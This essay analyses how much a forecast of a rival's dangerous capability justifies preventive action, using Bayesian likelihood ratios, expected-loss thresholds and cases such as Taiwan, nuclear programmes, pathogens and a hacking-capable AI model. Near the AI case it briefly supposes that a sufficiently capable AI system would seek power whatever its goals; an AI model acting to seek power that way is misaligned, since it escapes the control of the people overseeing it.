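# Pre-emptive action on forecasts of dangerous capability: what a forecast says about future power and what it leaves open about its use

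## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Anticipatory action means acting to stop a harm that has not begun. States have done this by bombing a reactor that had not yet produced a weapon, and by refusing to sell a rival the equipment needed to build a weapon. Such decisions usually rest on a forecast of what the other side will be able to do, and strategists, lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed over how much such a forecast can justify. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence, where the predicted danger may be a rival state's AI programme or an AI system itself.

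Suppose intelligence officers correctly tell a government that in five years a rival will have a weapon good enough to win a war between them. The officers know nothing more. They have no intercepted plans and no record of past quarrels, and they cannot tell whether the rival's leaders are ambitious or merely frightened. What does their report justify the government in doing?

The forecast alone surely justifies finding out more. It does not clearly justify an attack, because the rival might want the weapon only to deter others, or for a war with some third country. Real governments always know more about their rivals than this, but considering the forecast alone separates what it contributes from what the government already believed.

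In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that China's armed forces were well on the way to meeting a directive from the country's leader, Xi Jinping, to be able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan by 2027, should the order come, as Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reported. Three months later the US intelligence agencies judged that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and have no fixed timeline for unification, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). Both assessments can be true. But Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, noted that the second contradicts a widespread reading of a 2023 statement by William Burns, then director of the CIA. Burns had said that Xi had told his forces to be ready by 2027, and many people took this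 to mean that China would go to war that year.

### Capability, intention and forecast

A capability is what an actor could do if it chose to. An intention is what it plans to do, though people often use the word more loosely. *Understanding the Challenge of China's Rise*, a review of writing on the subject in English and Chinese, argues that any theory of intentions must define them as distinct from aspirations, motives, preferences and goals. In the Taiwan assessment, for example, the US agencies attributed to Beijing a goal (unification), a preference (to achieve it without force) and a conditional threat (to use force if necessary), but they found no current plan to invade in 2027. Only that last finding concerns an intention in the strict sense. Someone who confuses these four things could wrongly infer a plan for war from Beijing's openly declared goal of unification.

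Intentions also change. If a rival is five years from having a weapon, the danger depends on what its leaders will plan to do with it then, after reconsidering and perhaps after a change of leadership. That plan may not exist yet, in which case spies cannot discover it.

Security analysts often use the formula threat = intent × capability. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, uses it in *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security, and calls it a heuristic. Because the factors are multiplied, the threat is zero if either one is zero, so a large capability does not by itself create a large threat. The formula fits into a wider one, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The study warns that the factors in this wider formula do not behave like independent variables, since hostile actors adapt to what they encounter.

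A capability forecast is a prediction that a named actor or system, or simply some actor, will be able to do a given kind of harm by a given time. Forecasters do best when the outcome is forward-determined, meaning that causes already in place make it likely or certain, as when the money is there, the physics is known and the trend has been steady for years. They still make mistakes. *Striking First* (2006), a study of pre-emptive and preventive attack by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, points out that German leaders before 1914 overestimated how fast Russia's economy was developing. The five-year case assumes that the forecast is correct, which leaves the harder problem of whether and how the capability would be used.

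### Occupancy and direction

Occupancy means that some actor, named or not, will hold a capability. Direction is whether the holder will use it to do harm, and to whom. Neither is a standard term in strategic studies, where writers mostly use capability and intention. Those terms work well when everyone knows who the actor is. But a forecaster may be confident that somebody will be able to do a certain kind of damage by 2035 and have no idea who. Occupancy is then nearly certain, but analysts can't yet study the holder's intentions because they don't know who the holder will be.

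Direction breaks down into three questions, and an answer to one does not supply the others.

- **Will the holder use the capability at all?** A state can want a weapon for deterrence or prestige, or as something to trade away in a negotiation.
- **Against whom?** The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, observes that a rising power may endanger a state's allies more than the state itself, which is how American officials saw Iraq's nuclear ambitions in 1990 and again in 2003. A government can be sure that its rival will fight someone and still not know whether it is the target.
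- **When?** The date in a capability forecast is the earliest date of use. The actual date could fall decades later, or never.

The government in the five-year case has an answer on occupancy, but on these other questions it has only a lower bound on "when".

### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

Levy defines preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in the balance of power between two states. In his account, a state pre-empts when it expects an imminent attack and wants the advantage of moving first. Pre-emptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one soon because they fear a worse one later. According to RAND, a pre-emptive attacker would rather strike first than second, and a preventive attacker would rather fight sooner than later.

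The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, when Israeli leaders expected their neighbours to strike. RAND considers it arguably the only unambiguous pre-emptive war of the preceding century. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, was preventive. Levy cautions against applying these labels to whole wars, since most wars have several causes, and prefers to treat prevention as a motive or a strategy.

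The two kinds of attack require different knowledge. Leaders who think an attack is imminent face forces that already exist. Their difficulty, as RAND explains, is judging whether the enemy has committed itself to striking, because visible preparations do not always mean that it has. Leaders considering a preventive attack have to estimate forces that do not exist yet. They know even less that is specific about intentions, so they tend to rely on general beliefs about how rising powers behave, or about what a certain ideology or type of regime leads to.

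An attack based on a five-year forecast is therefore preventive almost by definition, since there is no imminent attack to pre-empt. The exceptions are cases where the government has learned something else, for instance that the rival has already decided to attack as soon as it is ready. Even then, RAND doubts that a distant attack is inevitable, because much can happen in the meantime to avert it.

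A shrinking opportunity to act can make a preventive attack feel like a pre-emptive one. Leaders in the Osirak case and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 faced a long-term threat that they believed they could remove only by acting at once. Their urgency came from the limited time they had to act, which did not bring the enemy's attack any nearer.

Vergara, in *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, contends that pre-emptive war differs from preventive war in how certain the coming wrong is, rather than how soon it will come, and that writers have focused on imminence because of a bias towards the near term. This is a reasonable challenge, since a certain attack next year may well give better grounds for action than a doubtful one next week. But the five-year case still fails Vergara's test, which requires certainty that someone's rights will be violated without justification. The government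 in that case is certain only that its rival will have a weapon.

Politicians often call preventive attacks "pre-emptive". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on threats "before they are fully formed". The US and British governments applied the word to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classes as preventive. Israeli officials called their attack on Iran in June 2025 a pre-emptive strike, although its stated purpose was to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The strategist Colin Gray argued in a 2007 monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute that the moral, political and military disputes over "preemption" had really all been about prevention. The choice of word matters because international law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence and usually rejects preventive ones, although the legal meaning of "imminent" is disputed.

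### The range of anticipatory action

Attack is one of many ways to respond to a forecast. Levy lists covert action, building up armaments, securing allies, other forms of containment and economic revitalisation as alternative responses to a loss of relative power, and finds that a state with such alternatives has less incentive for preventive war. *A Turn to Nuclear Counterproliferation* describes a "third option" between diplomacy and war, which includes sabotage, cyberstrikes, assassinations and limited military strikes. These are meant to prevent or delay another country's bomb, and often to buy time for diplomatic pressure to work. DeFrancia, in *Enforcing the nuclear nonproliferation regime*, lists sanctions, industrial sabotage, cyber attacks, targeted killings and military strikes among the coercive measures states have taken against nuclear programmes.

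| Action | What it does about the capability | What it costs if the rival meant no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Shows how far the programme has got | Some friction over access |
| Defences and alliances | Reduce the damage the rival could do | Money, and perhaps an arms build-up in reply |
| Export controls and sanctions | Slow the programme | Lost trade and lasting resentment |
| Sabotage and cyber attack | Break equipment and cause delay | A hostile act against a state that had committed none |
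| Limited strike | Destroys known facilities, often for a time | Deaths, and a risk of the war it was meant to avoid |
| War | Removes the capability or the government behind it | Mass killing to avert an attack that was never coming |

Mistaken actions do more harm and are harder to undo further down the table, so a government ought to have stronger evidence of hostility before taking them. Inspection needs hardly any, since one reason to inspect is to collect such evidence. Export controls can rest on the capability forecast and a modest worry about how the capability will be used, because officials can lift the controls later, whereas they cannot undo a war.

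The order is rough, because a broad embargo can do more harm than a small act of sabotage. A failed strike may leave the attacker worse off than waiting would have. Levy notes that if the target can rebuild within a few years, the gain from a limited strike may be too brief to be worth the risk.

### Strength of evidence and expected loss

"Stronger evidence" has an exact meaning. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for changing one's mind in the light of evidence, takes this form when two explanations compete:

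odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the other is. When the question is a rival's aims, the first explanation is that the rival is hostile and the second is that it is not. The evidence should raise the odds of hostility a good deal if the ratio is well above one, and leave them unchanged if the ratio is one.

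Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, used a fever to explain the idea in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book on intelligence analysis. A high temperature is good evidence that a patient is ill, but poor evidence of which illness they have. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 in every 100 people with influenza have a fever, compared with 1 in every 100 healthy people. The likelihood ratio for influenza against good health is then 60, so a doctor who started with odds of 1 to 20 for influenza should raise them to 60 to 20, or 3 to 1. If the doctor is instead choosing between influenza and a bacterial infection that also causes a fever in 60 of every 100 patients, the ratio is 1. The fever then leaves the odds unchanged, even if the doctor uses a more accurate thermometer.

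Heuer called evidence diagnostic when it changes the relative likelihood of competing explanations. He illustrated this with made-up data on whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. A public statement by Saddam Hussein that he would not retaliate has no diagnostic value, because he might say so whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are diagnostic, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it were preparing to retaliate. According to Heuer, analysts go wrong by collecting a lot of material that fits the explanation they favour without noticing that most of it fits the others equally well.

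A government deciding what to do has to weigh how bad each outcome would be as well as how probable it is. The expected loss of a policy is the sum of the losses from its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 100 chance of 100,000 deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths.

This is why a preventive attack can tempt leaders who are far from convinced that their rival is hostile. RAND observes that when a potentially aggressive neighbour is about to acquire nuclear weapons, leaders may need to believe only that it might attack, not that it will.

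## The argument that a capability forecast says little about hostile use

Leaders who fear that a neighbour might attack usually feared it before any forecast arrived. How much should the forecast add to that fear? One argument holds that it should add very little, because the causes that make a capability predictable mostly have nothing to do with what its holder wants:

1. A capability forecast rests on causes, such as economic growth, talent and general technology, that work alike for hostile and peaceful actors.
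2. The capability has many possible uses and many possible targets.
3. Evidence that is about as likely under either aim barely changes belief about the aim.
4. So the forecast supports belief in occupancy and hardly changes belief about direction.

A "hostile" actor here is one that will use the capability to attack someone who has not attacked it. Every other actor is "peaceful", including a state that wants a weapon only as a deterrent.

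The parts of the argument come from different writers. The political scientists Scobell and He come close to the conclusion in *Half right, all wrong* (2026), an essay on American views of China, when they write that "capabilities alone do not reveal intent". The third premise is Heuer's point about diagnostic evidence. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he has analysts draw up a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then move any item that fits every hypothesis to a separate list of deleted evidence. If the argument is right, a capability forecast belongs on that list when analysts are asking what a rival wants, however much it matters to what the rival can do.

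CIA analysts had tried a numerical version of the same idea decades earlier. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972) describes tests in which analysts assigned a likelihood ratio to each new item of evidence, such as 2 to 1 for a troop deployment, and a computer updated the odds of war. The analysts gave no running opinion of their own on whether a war was coming.

A government can treat a capability forecast in the same way, by asking how likely this actor would be to reach the capability if it were hostile, and how likely if it were peaceful. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that the two probabilities are close. Premise 2 helps explain why, since peaceful actors acquire a capability when it has uses they want. Premise 2 also applies to the choice of victim, since even a hostile state may intend its long-range missile for any of several enemies.

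### How far the forecast should move the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 1,000 actors are hostile, and that 95% of the hostile actors and 85% of the peaceful ones will reach some capability. Then 95 hostile actors and 765 peaceful ones will have it. A government that learns from a forecast that a particular actor will have the capability should raise its probability that the actor is hostile from 10% to about 11% (95 out of 860). The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.85, or about 1.12.

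The result hardly depends on the figure of 95%. If every hostile actor reached the capability, the probability would still rise only to 100 out of 865, or 11.6%, because most peaceful actors reach it too. The strongest point in the argument's favour seems to be that the more confidently a forecaster can predict a capability without knowing the holder's aims, the less one can infer about those aims from the capability.

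A forecast that the actor would fall short would be more informative. Only 5 hostile actors and 135 peaceful ones fall short, so the probability of hostility would drop to 3.6%.

More evidence of the same kind doesn't help much. Raising the probability from 10% to 50% would take about 20 independent items, each with a ratio of 1.12. But reports on a rival's steel output, its engineers and its defence budget all reflect the same growing economy, so they are not independent. An analyst who already knows the economy is growing fast should expect the next sign of growth whatever the rival's aims are, and should give it a ratio close to 1.

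### The same result in bits

Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, like the toss of a fair coin. A lopsided question contains less uncertainty, because someone who always guesses the likelier answer will usually be right. If p is the probability of hostility, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

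At p = 0.10, a government would learn about 0.47 bits on average from a source that always revealed whether the actor was hostile.

To find the forecast's contribution, work out how much uncertainty remains after each possible forecast, and take the average:

- With probability 0.86 the forecast is that the actor will reach the capability. The probability of hostility is then 11%, which leaves 0.501 bits of uncertainty.
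- With probability 0.14 the forecast is that it will not. The probability of hostility is then 3.6%, which leaves 0.222 bits.

The weighted average is 0.462 bits, compared with 0.469 at the start. The forecast therefore provides about 0.007 of the 0.47 bits needed to settle the matter, or roughly 1.4%.

A forecast that raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 11% leaves the government slightly less certain than before, because 11% is closer to an even chance. Bits measure uncertainty, not what is at stake. An 11% chance of disaster may well be a reason to act, but a 10% chance was nearly as good a reason, unless the forecast also raises the estimate of the damage the actor could do.

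### When the forecast is good evidence of hostility

The result is very different for a costly programme with a single purpose. If 60% of hostile actors and 5% of peaceful ones would pursue it, learning that an actor is pursuing it multiplies the odds that the actor is hostile by 12.

| | Broad capability | Costly single-purpose programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile actors who get it (of 100) | 95 | 60 |
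| Peaceful actors who get it (of 900) | 765 | 45 |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.12 | 12 |
| Probability that a holder is hostile | 11% | 57% |
| Information about the aim (of 0.47 bits) | 0.007 | 0.13 |

The forecast of the single-purpose programme carries about 19 times as much information. Acting on it would still carry a large chance of a mistake, since 45 of the 105 holders are peaceful, but no sensible government would ignore it. The argument therefore works when actors get the capability as a by-product of things that nearly everyone wants, but not when they have to choose it for its own sake and give up a lot to get it.

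A technology can also change in this respect over time. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied how easily states can tell military from civilian uses of 24 technologies, including long-range rockets. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launching facilities. A forecast of more Soviet boosters would then have been poor evidence of more missiles. By 1971 space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known sites, while missiles sat in hardened silos, so American analysts could easily tell the two programmes apart. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the changes in the rockets and only slightly to better satellites.

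A forecast of more silos was therefore a forecast of more weapons, but it did not show that Moscow planned to fire them. Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 episodes, some covering the same technology in different periods, and found that military uses were easy to distinguish from civilian ones in 18 of them. This finding is compatible with premise 2, because a foreign observer may recognize a battleship as a warship and still not know whether its owner means to guard a coast with it or attack one.

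### Testing the premises on four cases

Premise 3 follows from Bayes' rule, so no example can refute it. Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims, and they hold much better in some cases than in others.

A state that grows richer can pay for a bigger army whether its government wants conquest or safety, so premise 1 fits this case well. A large conventional army also has many uses and possible opponents, as premise 2 requires. But growth rarely explains all of a military build-up. Xi chose to issue his directive on Taiwan, and Army Times reported that the Pentagon also believed China was refining options to take the island by "brute force" if needed. A government with no thought of fighting over Taiwan would be unlikely to do either. Such evidence bears on how China might use its army and against whom.

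Troop movements can be weak evidence that an invasion is coming. Zlotnick describes a great power that threatens a small neighbour and then moves troops towards the border. Earlier threats and military alerts had already persuaded the analyst that the great power would either invade or apply extreme pressure just short of invasion. It would move troops in either case, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 to 1, although the movements look like strong evidence of invasion in hindsight.

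Taiwan presents much the same difficulty. Scobell and He describe Beijing's preferred approach as a mixture of economic incentives, political pressure and coercion below the level of war. Even a government following that approach would want a force that could credibly invade. China's build-up is therefore good evidence that Beijing is not indifferent to Taiwan, but much weaker evidence that it would choose invasion over coercion. The US intelligence agencies also reported, as Liang noted, that Chinese officials recognise that an amphibious invasion would be extremely challenging and carry a high risk of failure, which gives Beijing a practical reason to prefer coercion.

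Someone has to decide to build a secret weapons plant, fund it and keep it hidden. It is not a by-product of growth, so premise 1 largely fails. Premise 2 fails for civilian uses, though the weapons could still serve for deterrence or against any of several enemies. A likelihood ratio of 12 might be about right, provided that observers identify the plant correctly.

Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear, chemical and biological technology as hard to sort into military and civilian uses. Suppose that spies always recognise a real weapons plant but also mistake 20% of innocent programmes for one. They would then report a weapons plant in 68 of the 100 hostile states and 216 of the 900 peaceful ones. The probability that a reported state is hostile would be 24%, compared with 57% if the spies made no mistakes. Zlotnick adds that analysts tend to believe or dismiss a doubtful report according to what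 they already think, so a government that is already suspicious may not lower its estimate to allow for false reports.

**A pathogen with no civilian use** looks like the clearest exception to the argument. Apart from research on defences, a peaceful state has little reason to make one, so neither shared causes nor innocent uses can explain its existence. Part of premise 2 still holds, because a contagious agent could harm many countries, including the one that released it, and its existence does not identify an intended victim.

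However, forecasters will more often predict that a country will be able to make a pathogen than that it will make one. The ability comes from general biotechnology, which Vaynman and Volpe describe as part of many sectors of the world economy, even though only specialised military units handle the warfare agents. Some of those agents are also microscopic and so easy to hide. A prediction that a country will be *able* to produce the pathogen by 2035 therefore resembles the broad capability in the table, with a ratio just above 1. Good evidence that it *is producing* the pathogen resembles the single-purpose programme. Officials can easily blur this difference when they speak loosely of a country's "biological weapons capability".

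**A general-purpose AI model.** This case fits the argument best of the four. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. The company did not train it on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A developer that only wanted a better programming assistant could have built a model just as capable of breaking into computers.

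The trend was also visible in advance. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best available models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. The institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers directed it to attack and gave it network access. Someone extending that trend could have roughly predicted this ability without knowing whether anyone intended to use it.

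Premise 2 also holds, since a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair or exploit it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw, and OpenBSD's maintainers fixed it. A criminal with the same model could have found the same flaw and exploited it.

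The argument that a capability forecast says little about hostile use would apply much less well to a model that a developer had trained specifically to attack one country's power grid. The argument is also about the people who hold a model. If the AI system is itself the actor, one can also reply that a sufficiently capable system would seek power whatever its final goals.

### Are those who reach a capability a fair sample?

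A critic can object that premise 1 ignores selection. Acquiring a dangerous capability usually takes effort, and the actors that make the effort may be the most ambitious or the most afraid. If so, having the capability is some evidence of an actor's aims.

The objection is sound, but selection can move the likelihood ratio either way. Start again with 100 hostile actors and 900 peaceful ones.

- **If ambition drives the effort, and ambition goes with hostility, the ratio rises.** Suppose that 95% of hostile actors reach the capability but only 40% of peaceful ones do. The ratio is then about 2.4, and the probability of hostility rises from 10% to 21%.
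- **If fear drives the effort, and the frightened want only to deter attack, the ratio can fall below 1.** Suppose that 80% of peaceful actors reach the capability and only 50% of hostile ones do. The ratio is then about 0.63, and the probability of hostility falls to 6.5%. The forecast has become mild evidence of peaceful aims.

North Korea may be an example of selection by fear. In a 2017 Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Do the Trump administration hawks understand the difference*, Bonnie Kristian of the think tank Defense Priorities argued that Kim Jong-un wanted nuclear weapons to stay in power, by making an American invasion unthinkable. Kristian pointed out that Russia and China had larger arsenals and more reliable missiles, yet nobody proposed to strike them. The comparison is limited, because Washington may hold back as much from fear of retaliation as from any judgement about Russian and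 Chinese aims. But Kristian's account of Kim's motive is plausible, and if most states that build bombs share that motive, a nuclear programme is weaker evidence of a planned attack than it first appears.

Ambition and fear can also drive the same government. Scobell and He see China as a powerful state that considers itself vulnerable. Fear does not guarantee peace either, since a frightened state may strike first. An analyst who invokes selection therefore has to show which motive is at work, and the capability forecast will not help with that. Other evidence may not help either. Rosato (2014) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably indicates its intentions, though that claim is far broader than this argument needs.

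Selection matters far more when a capability is hard to get, because more actors drop out along the way. If 85% of peaceful actors will reach the capability anyway, even the most extreme selection for hostility cannot raise the probability of hostility above 11.6%. With AI, selection could weaken over time. The few companies that can afford to train a leading model are certainly ambitious, though mainly commercially, while those who obtain similar abilities later and more cheaply will have been selected much less strongly.

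Selection concerns aims an actor already had, and the calculations so far treat those aims as fixed. Zlotnick warns about evidence that influences an opponent's policy instead of reflecting it. In 1962 President Kennedy publicly warned against placing strategic missiles in Cuba. An analyst applying Bayes' rule mechanically might have reasoned that Kennedy was more likely to say this if missiles were on their way, and so raised the odds that they were. But Kennedy hoped the warning would dissuade the Soviet leadership from sending them, and success would have lowered the odds. A new capability could likewise change what its holder wants, and the reply that power itself produces hostile use builds on that possibility.

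### A named actor or somebody

Forecasts about China's forces specify who will hold the future capability. In April 2026, Anthropic predicted that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to actors with no commitment to using them safely, but it did not name who would gain them.

The chance that somebody will be hostile rises with the number of actors who gain a capability. Suppose that 20 actors will gain it and that each has an 11% chance of being hostile, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them is hostile is 1 − 0.89²⁰, or about 90%. So a forecast that a capability will spread widely can make it very likely that somebody will misuse it. In this case, the argument supports only the narrower conclusion that the forecast hardly changes how likely *any particular actor* is to be hostile.

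The 90% figure comes from the number of holders and the 10% who were hostile to begin with. It would be lower if the holders tended to share the same aims, because they would then be more likely to all be peaceful. The figure also doesn't show which holders are hostile, so a government that attacked one of the 20 at random would have an 89% chance of hitting a peaceful one.

A capability forecast does support protection that works whoever the attacker turns out to be. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI analysts can no longer assume a small number of rational state adversaries, because the technology is spreading through companies, universities and open-source projects. Anthropic did not need to know who might attack OpenBSD before reporting the flaw. It initially gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical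 software, so that they could repair their systems before others had comparable models. In October 2026 it extended access to its most capable models, at one of three levels, to security professionals who apply and qualify. By screening applicants, Anthropic is trying to learn how each one would use the models.

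## When a forecast can justify action without evidence of hostility

A forecast can give a government a stronger reason to act against a rival even if it reveals almost nothing new about the rival's aims. Suppose that a neighbour armed only with artillery has about a 10% chance of attacking, and a forecast then shows that it will have nuclear weapons in five years. The chance of an attack may still be about 10%, but an attack would then kill far more people.

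A forecast can therefore justify action even if it hardly changes the odds of hostility. Whether the larger possible loss justifies a strike depends on the losses the strike would cause and how likely it is to work.

### The threshold for a strike

Let p be the probability that the rival will use the capability to attack, and L the loss if it does. Let s be the probability that striking first works, meaning that it removes the danger for good, and K the loss the government incurs by striking, whether or not the strike works.

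A government that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. A government that strikes pays K for certain, and still faces the old danger if the strike fails, so its expected loss is K + (1 − s)pL. Striking is better when

K + (1 − s)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > K/(sL)

If L is 100, K is 10 and s is 0.5, the government should strike only if it puts the chance of hostile use above 20%. If L rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to 2%. A government that believes the chance is 10% should therefore hold back in the first case and strike in the second, although its view of the rival's intentions is the same in both.

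Explanations of what leaders actually do use the same quantities. Levy expects leaders' motive for preventive war to depend on how likely they think a future war is, how far behind they expect to be by then, and whether they could win now with acceptable losses.

The American judge Richard Posner defended this way of deciding in *Preventive War Commentary* (2004), written after the invasion of Iraq. He argued that a threat need not be imminent before a state may go to war, and that a rational decision compares costs and benefits. In his example, an adversary has a 50% chance of attacking later and inflicting a loss of 100, while a preventive strike costs 5. Posner called such a war "cost-justified". The sociologist Kieran Healy mocked the example in *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004).

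The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends mostly on the assumptions. Posner assumes a 50% chance of attack, which a capability forecast does not supply, and a strike that always succeeds. If the strike works only half the time, the chance of attack must exceed 10% to justify it, so at 11% the case for striking nearly disappears.

The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Posner compares costs and benefits "to the nation". Suppose that a strike inflicts losses of 10 on the attacking state and 20 on the people it bombs. An impartial government would count both and set K at 30, which raises the threshold in the first case from 20% to 60%. It would also add to L whatever the rival's own people would suffer in a war that their leaders started, so counting everyone's losses does not always raise the threshold. However, only the deaths from the strike are certain, because the rival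 might never start a war.

A state that doesn't strike may have to pay to deter its rival. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes a route to war in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of trying to eliminate the threat. If deterring the rival for as long as it has the weapon costs 5, and a successful strike would save that money, the threshold falls from 20% to 15%.

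### When a failed strike makes an enemy

A state that has just survived an air raid may well want revenge, even if it had not considered attacking before. The simple rule leaves this out because it treats a failed strike as money wasted. RAND advises leaders to estimate the results of failure as well as success and to weight each by its probability.

Suppose that after a failed strike the chance of hostile use is 50%, whatever it was before. The expected loss from striking is then 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 35, so striking is better only if p exceeds 35%. This assumption favors striking, since it implies that a rival certain to attack would become less likely to attack after surviving a strike. If a failed strike instead makes half of all peaceful targets hostile and leaves hostile ones unchanged, the threshold is about 47%.

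| Assumption | Threshold if L = 100 | Threshold if L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A failed strike changes nothing | 20% | 2% |
| A failed strike leaves a 50% chance of hostile use | 35% | 26% |
| A failed strike turns half of peaceful targets hostile | 47% | 35% |
| A failed strike changes nothing, but K is always a tenth of L | 20% | 20% |

If a strike might make a peaceful state hostile, a tenfold rise in the potential loss no longer cuts the probability of hostility needed to justify the strike by a factor of ten. This is because a worse weapon increases both the benefit of disarming a hostile state and the danger of provoking a peaceful one.

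The harm from striking, K, often grows with the loss, L. A country able to build a terrible weapon is likely to have a large economy, strong conventional forces and perhaps powerful allies. If K rises in proportion to L, the threshold does not fall. But K need not rise that fast, because an attacker who strikes before the new weapon exists faces only the rival's existing forces. Once the rival has nuclear weapons, RAND treats destroying all of them as a minimum requirement for a strike in all but the most desperate circumstances.

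When a strike would be nearly as harmful as the attack it is meant to prevent, even a little doubt that the attack will come is a reason to hold back. With K at 80, L at 100 and s at 0.9, the government would have to be at least 89% sure of the attack to justify striking. RAND sees the Cuban missile crisis in roughly this way. American leaders had some chance of settling the crisis by other means, and fighting Soviet forces in Cuba was so risky that those means were worth trying.

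In *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines*, Colin Gray (2007) is more willing to accept such gambles. Gray thinks intelligence need only be "good enough", because requiring perfect knowledge would rule out every preventive war. But Gray also requires a high probability of military success and benefits far greater than the costs. These conditions mean a large s and a small K, so they exclude many of the strikes a frightened government might consider.

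The economist John Quiggin doubts that governments can estimate any of these quantities fairly. Replying to Posner in *Consequentialism for beginners* (2004), he argued that people overrate both their own competence and the malice of those unlike themselves. These errors raise both p and s. Suppose the true figures are a 15% chance of attack and a strike that works half the time, but planners believe 30% and 80%. They will attack because 30% exceeds the 12.5% threshold implied by their estimates. They should have held back, because the true threshold is 20% and the true chance of attack is only 15%. Quiggin therefore prefers a general rule against preventive war to a fresh calculation in each case, with an exception for clear and imminent threats.

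One reader, Eve Garrard, objected that overconfidence affects decisions to stay out of a war just as much. The objection is fair, and a rule against preventive war will sometimes forbid a strike that would have saved lives. The best answer is that a government that holds back can usually still attack later, but it cannot undo an attack.

### The value of waiting

A government that can strike later should compare striking now both with never striking and with waiting for better evidence. Suppose the chance of hostile use is 40%, L is 100, K is 10 and s is 0.5, and assume for simplicity that a failed strike does not make the target more hostile. The expected loss is 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 from striking now and 0.4 × 100 = 40 from never striking, so the government should strike if these are its only options.

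Now suppose the government can wait for a signal of the rival's aims that is right 90% of the time, whether the rival is hostile or peaceful. The rival will not attack before the signal arrives, but by then it will have dispersed or buried some of its equipment, so a strike will work only 45% of the time. The government will strike if the signal indicates hostility and otherwise leave the rival alone.

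| Rival and signal | Probability | Loss | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile, and the government strikes | 36% | 10 + 55 = 65 | 23.4 |
| Hostile, but the signal is wrong and there is no strike | 4% | 100 | 4.0 |
| Peaceful, but the signal is wrong and the government strikes | 6% | 10 | 0.6 |
| Peaceful, and there is no strike | 54% | 0 | 0 |

Waiting leads to a total loss of 28, slightly better than striking now, even though the later strike is less likely to work. It also cuts the chance of bombing a peaceful country from 60% to 6%. The advantage grows much larger if a failed strike turns half of peaceful targets hostile. The loss from striking now would then be 45, which is worse than doing nothing, while the loss from waiting would be just under 30.

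The case for waiting can fail in several ways. With the original figures, and changing one thing at a time, waiting is worse than striking now if:

- the later strike works less than about 39% of the time;
- the signal is right less than 80% of the time;
- the later strike costs more than about 15, instead of 10.

Quiggin makes a general case for delay in *Incompleteness and the precautionary principle* (2004). Forecasts of a project's outcome always leave things out, and because surprises are usually unpleasant, the forecasts are usually too hopeful. The error is largest where people understand the problem least, and wars are among the least predictable undertakings. The results of waiting a few months are much easier to foresee, since the threat will either grow or fade. Quiggin's example is the decision to invade Iraq in March 2003 instead of letting the UN inspectors under Hans Blix finish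 their work.

Quiggin relies on research about investment. A firm that can build a factory now or next year should sometimes wait even if the factory looks profitable today, because it cannot get its money back if demand collapses. Being able to decide later has value in itself, which economists call option value. Quiggin treats going to war as the same kind of irreversible investment.

One of Quiggin's readers objected that a threat may not only grow but also materialise and destroy the ability to respond. Quiggin accepted a version of this. While it seemed plausible that Saddam Hussein was about to get nuclear weapons, it was reasonable to say that waiting could bring a large, sudden jump in the cost of fighting him. This concession is important because the forecasts that worry governments most are often forecasts of such a jump. If K goes from 10 to 50 on the day the rival tests a bomb,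 a signal that arrives the next day is of little use.

Waiting is worthwhile only while useful evidence is still to come, so the argument for waiting does not justify delaying forever. When another reader asked whether it would apply again every month, Quiggin replied that a large enough expected benefit from acting outweighs the gain from delay. Gray warns that requests for more time for diplomacy or sanctions are very often attempts to stall. A government can guard against stalling by deciding in advance what it expects to learn and by when.

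Better spying can supply some of that evidence, but the government has to wait to learn any decision that the rival's leaders have not yet made.

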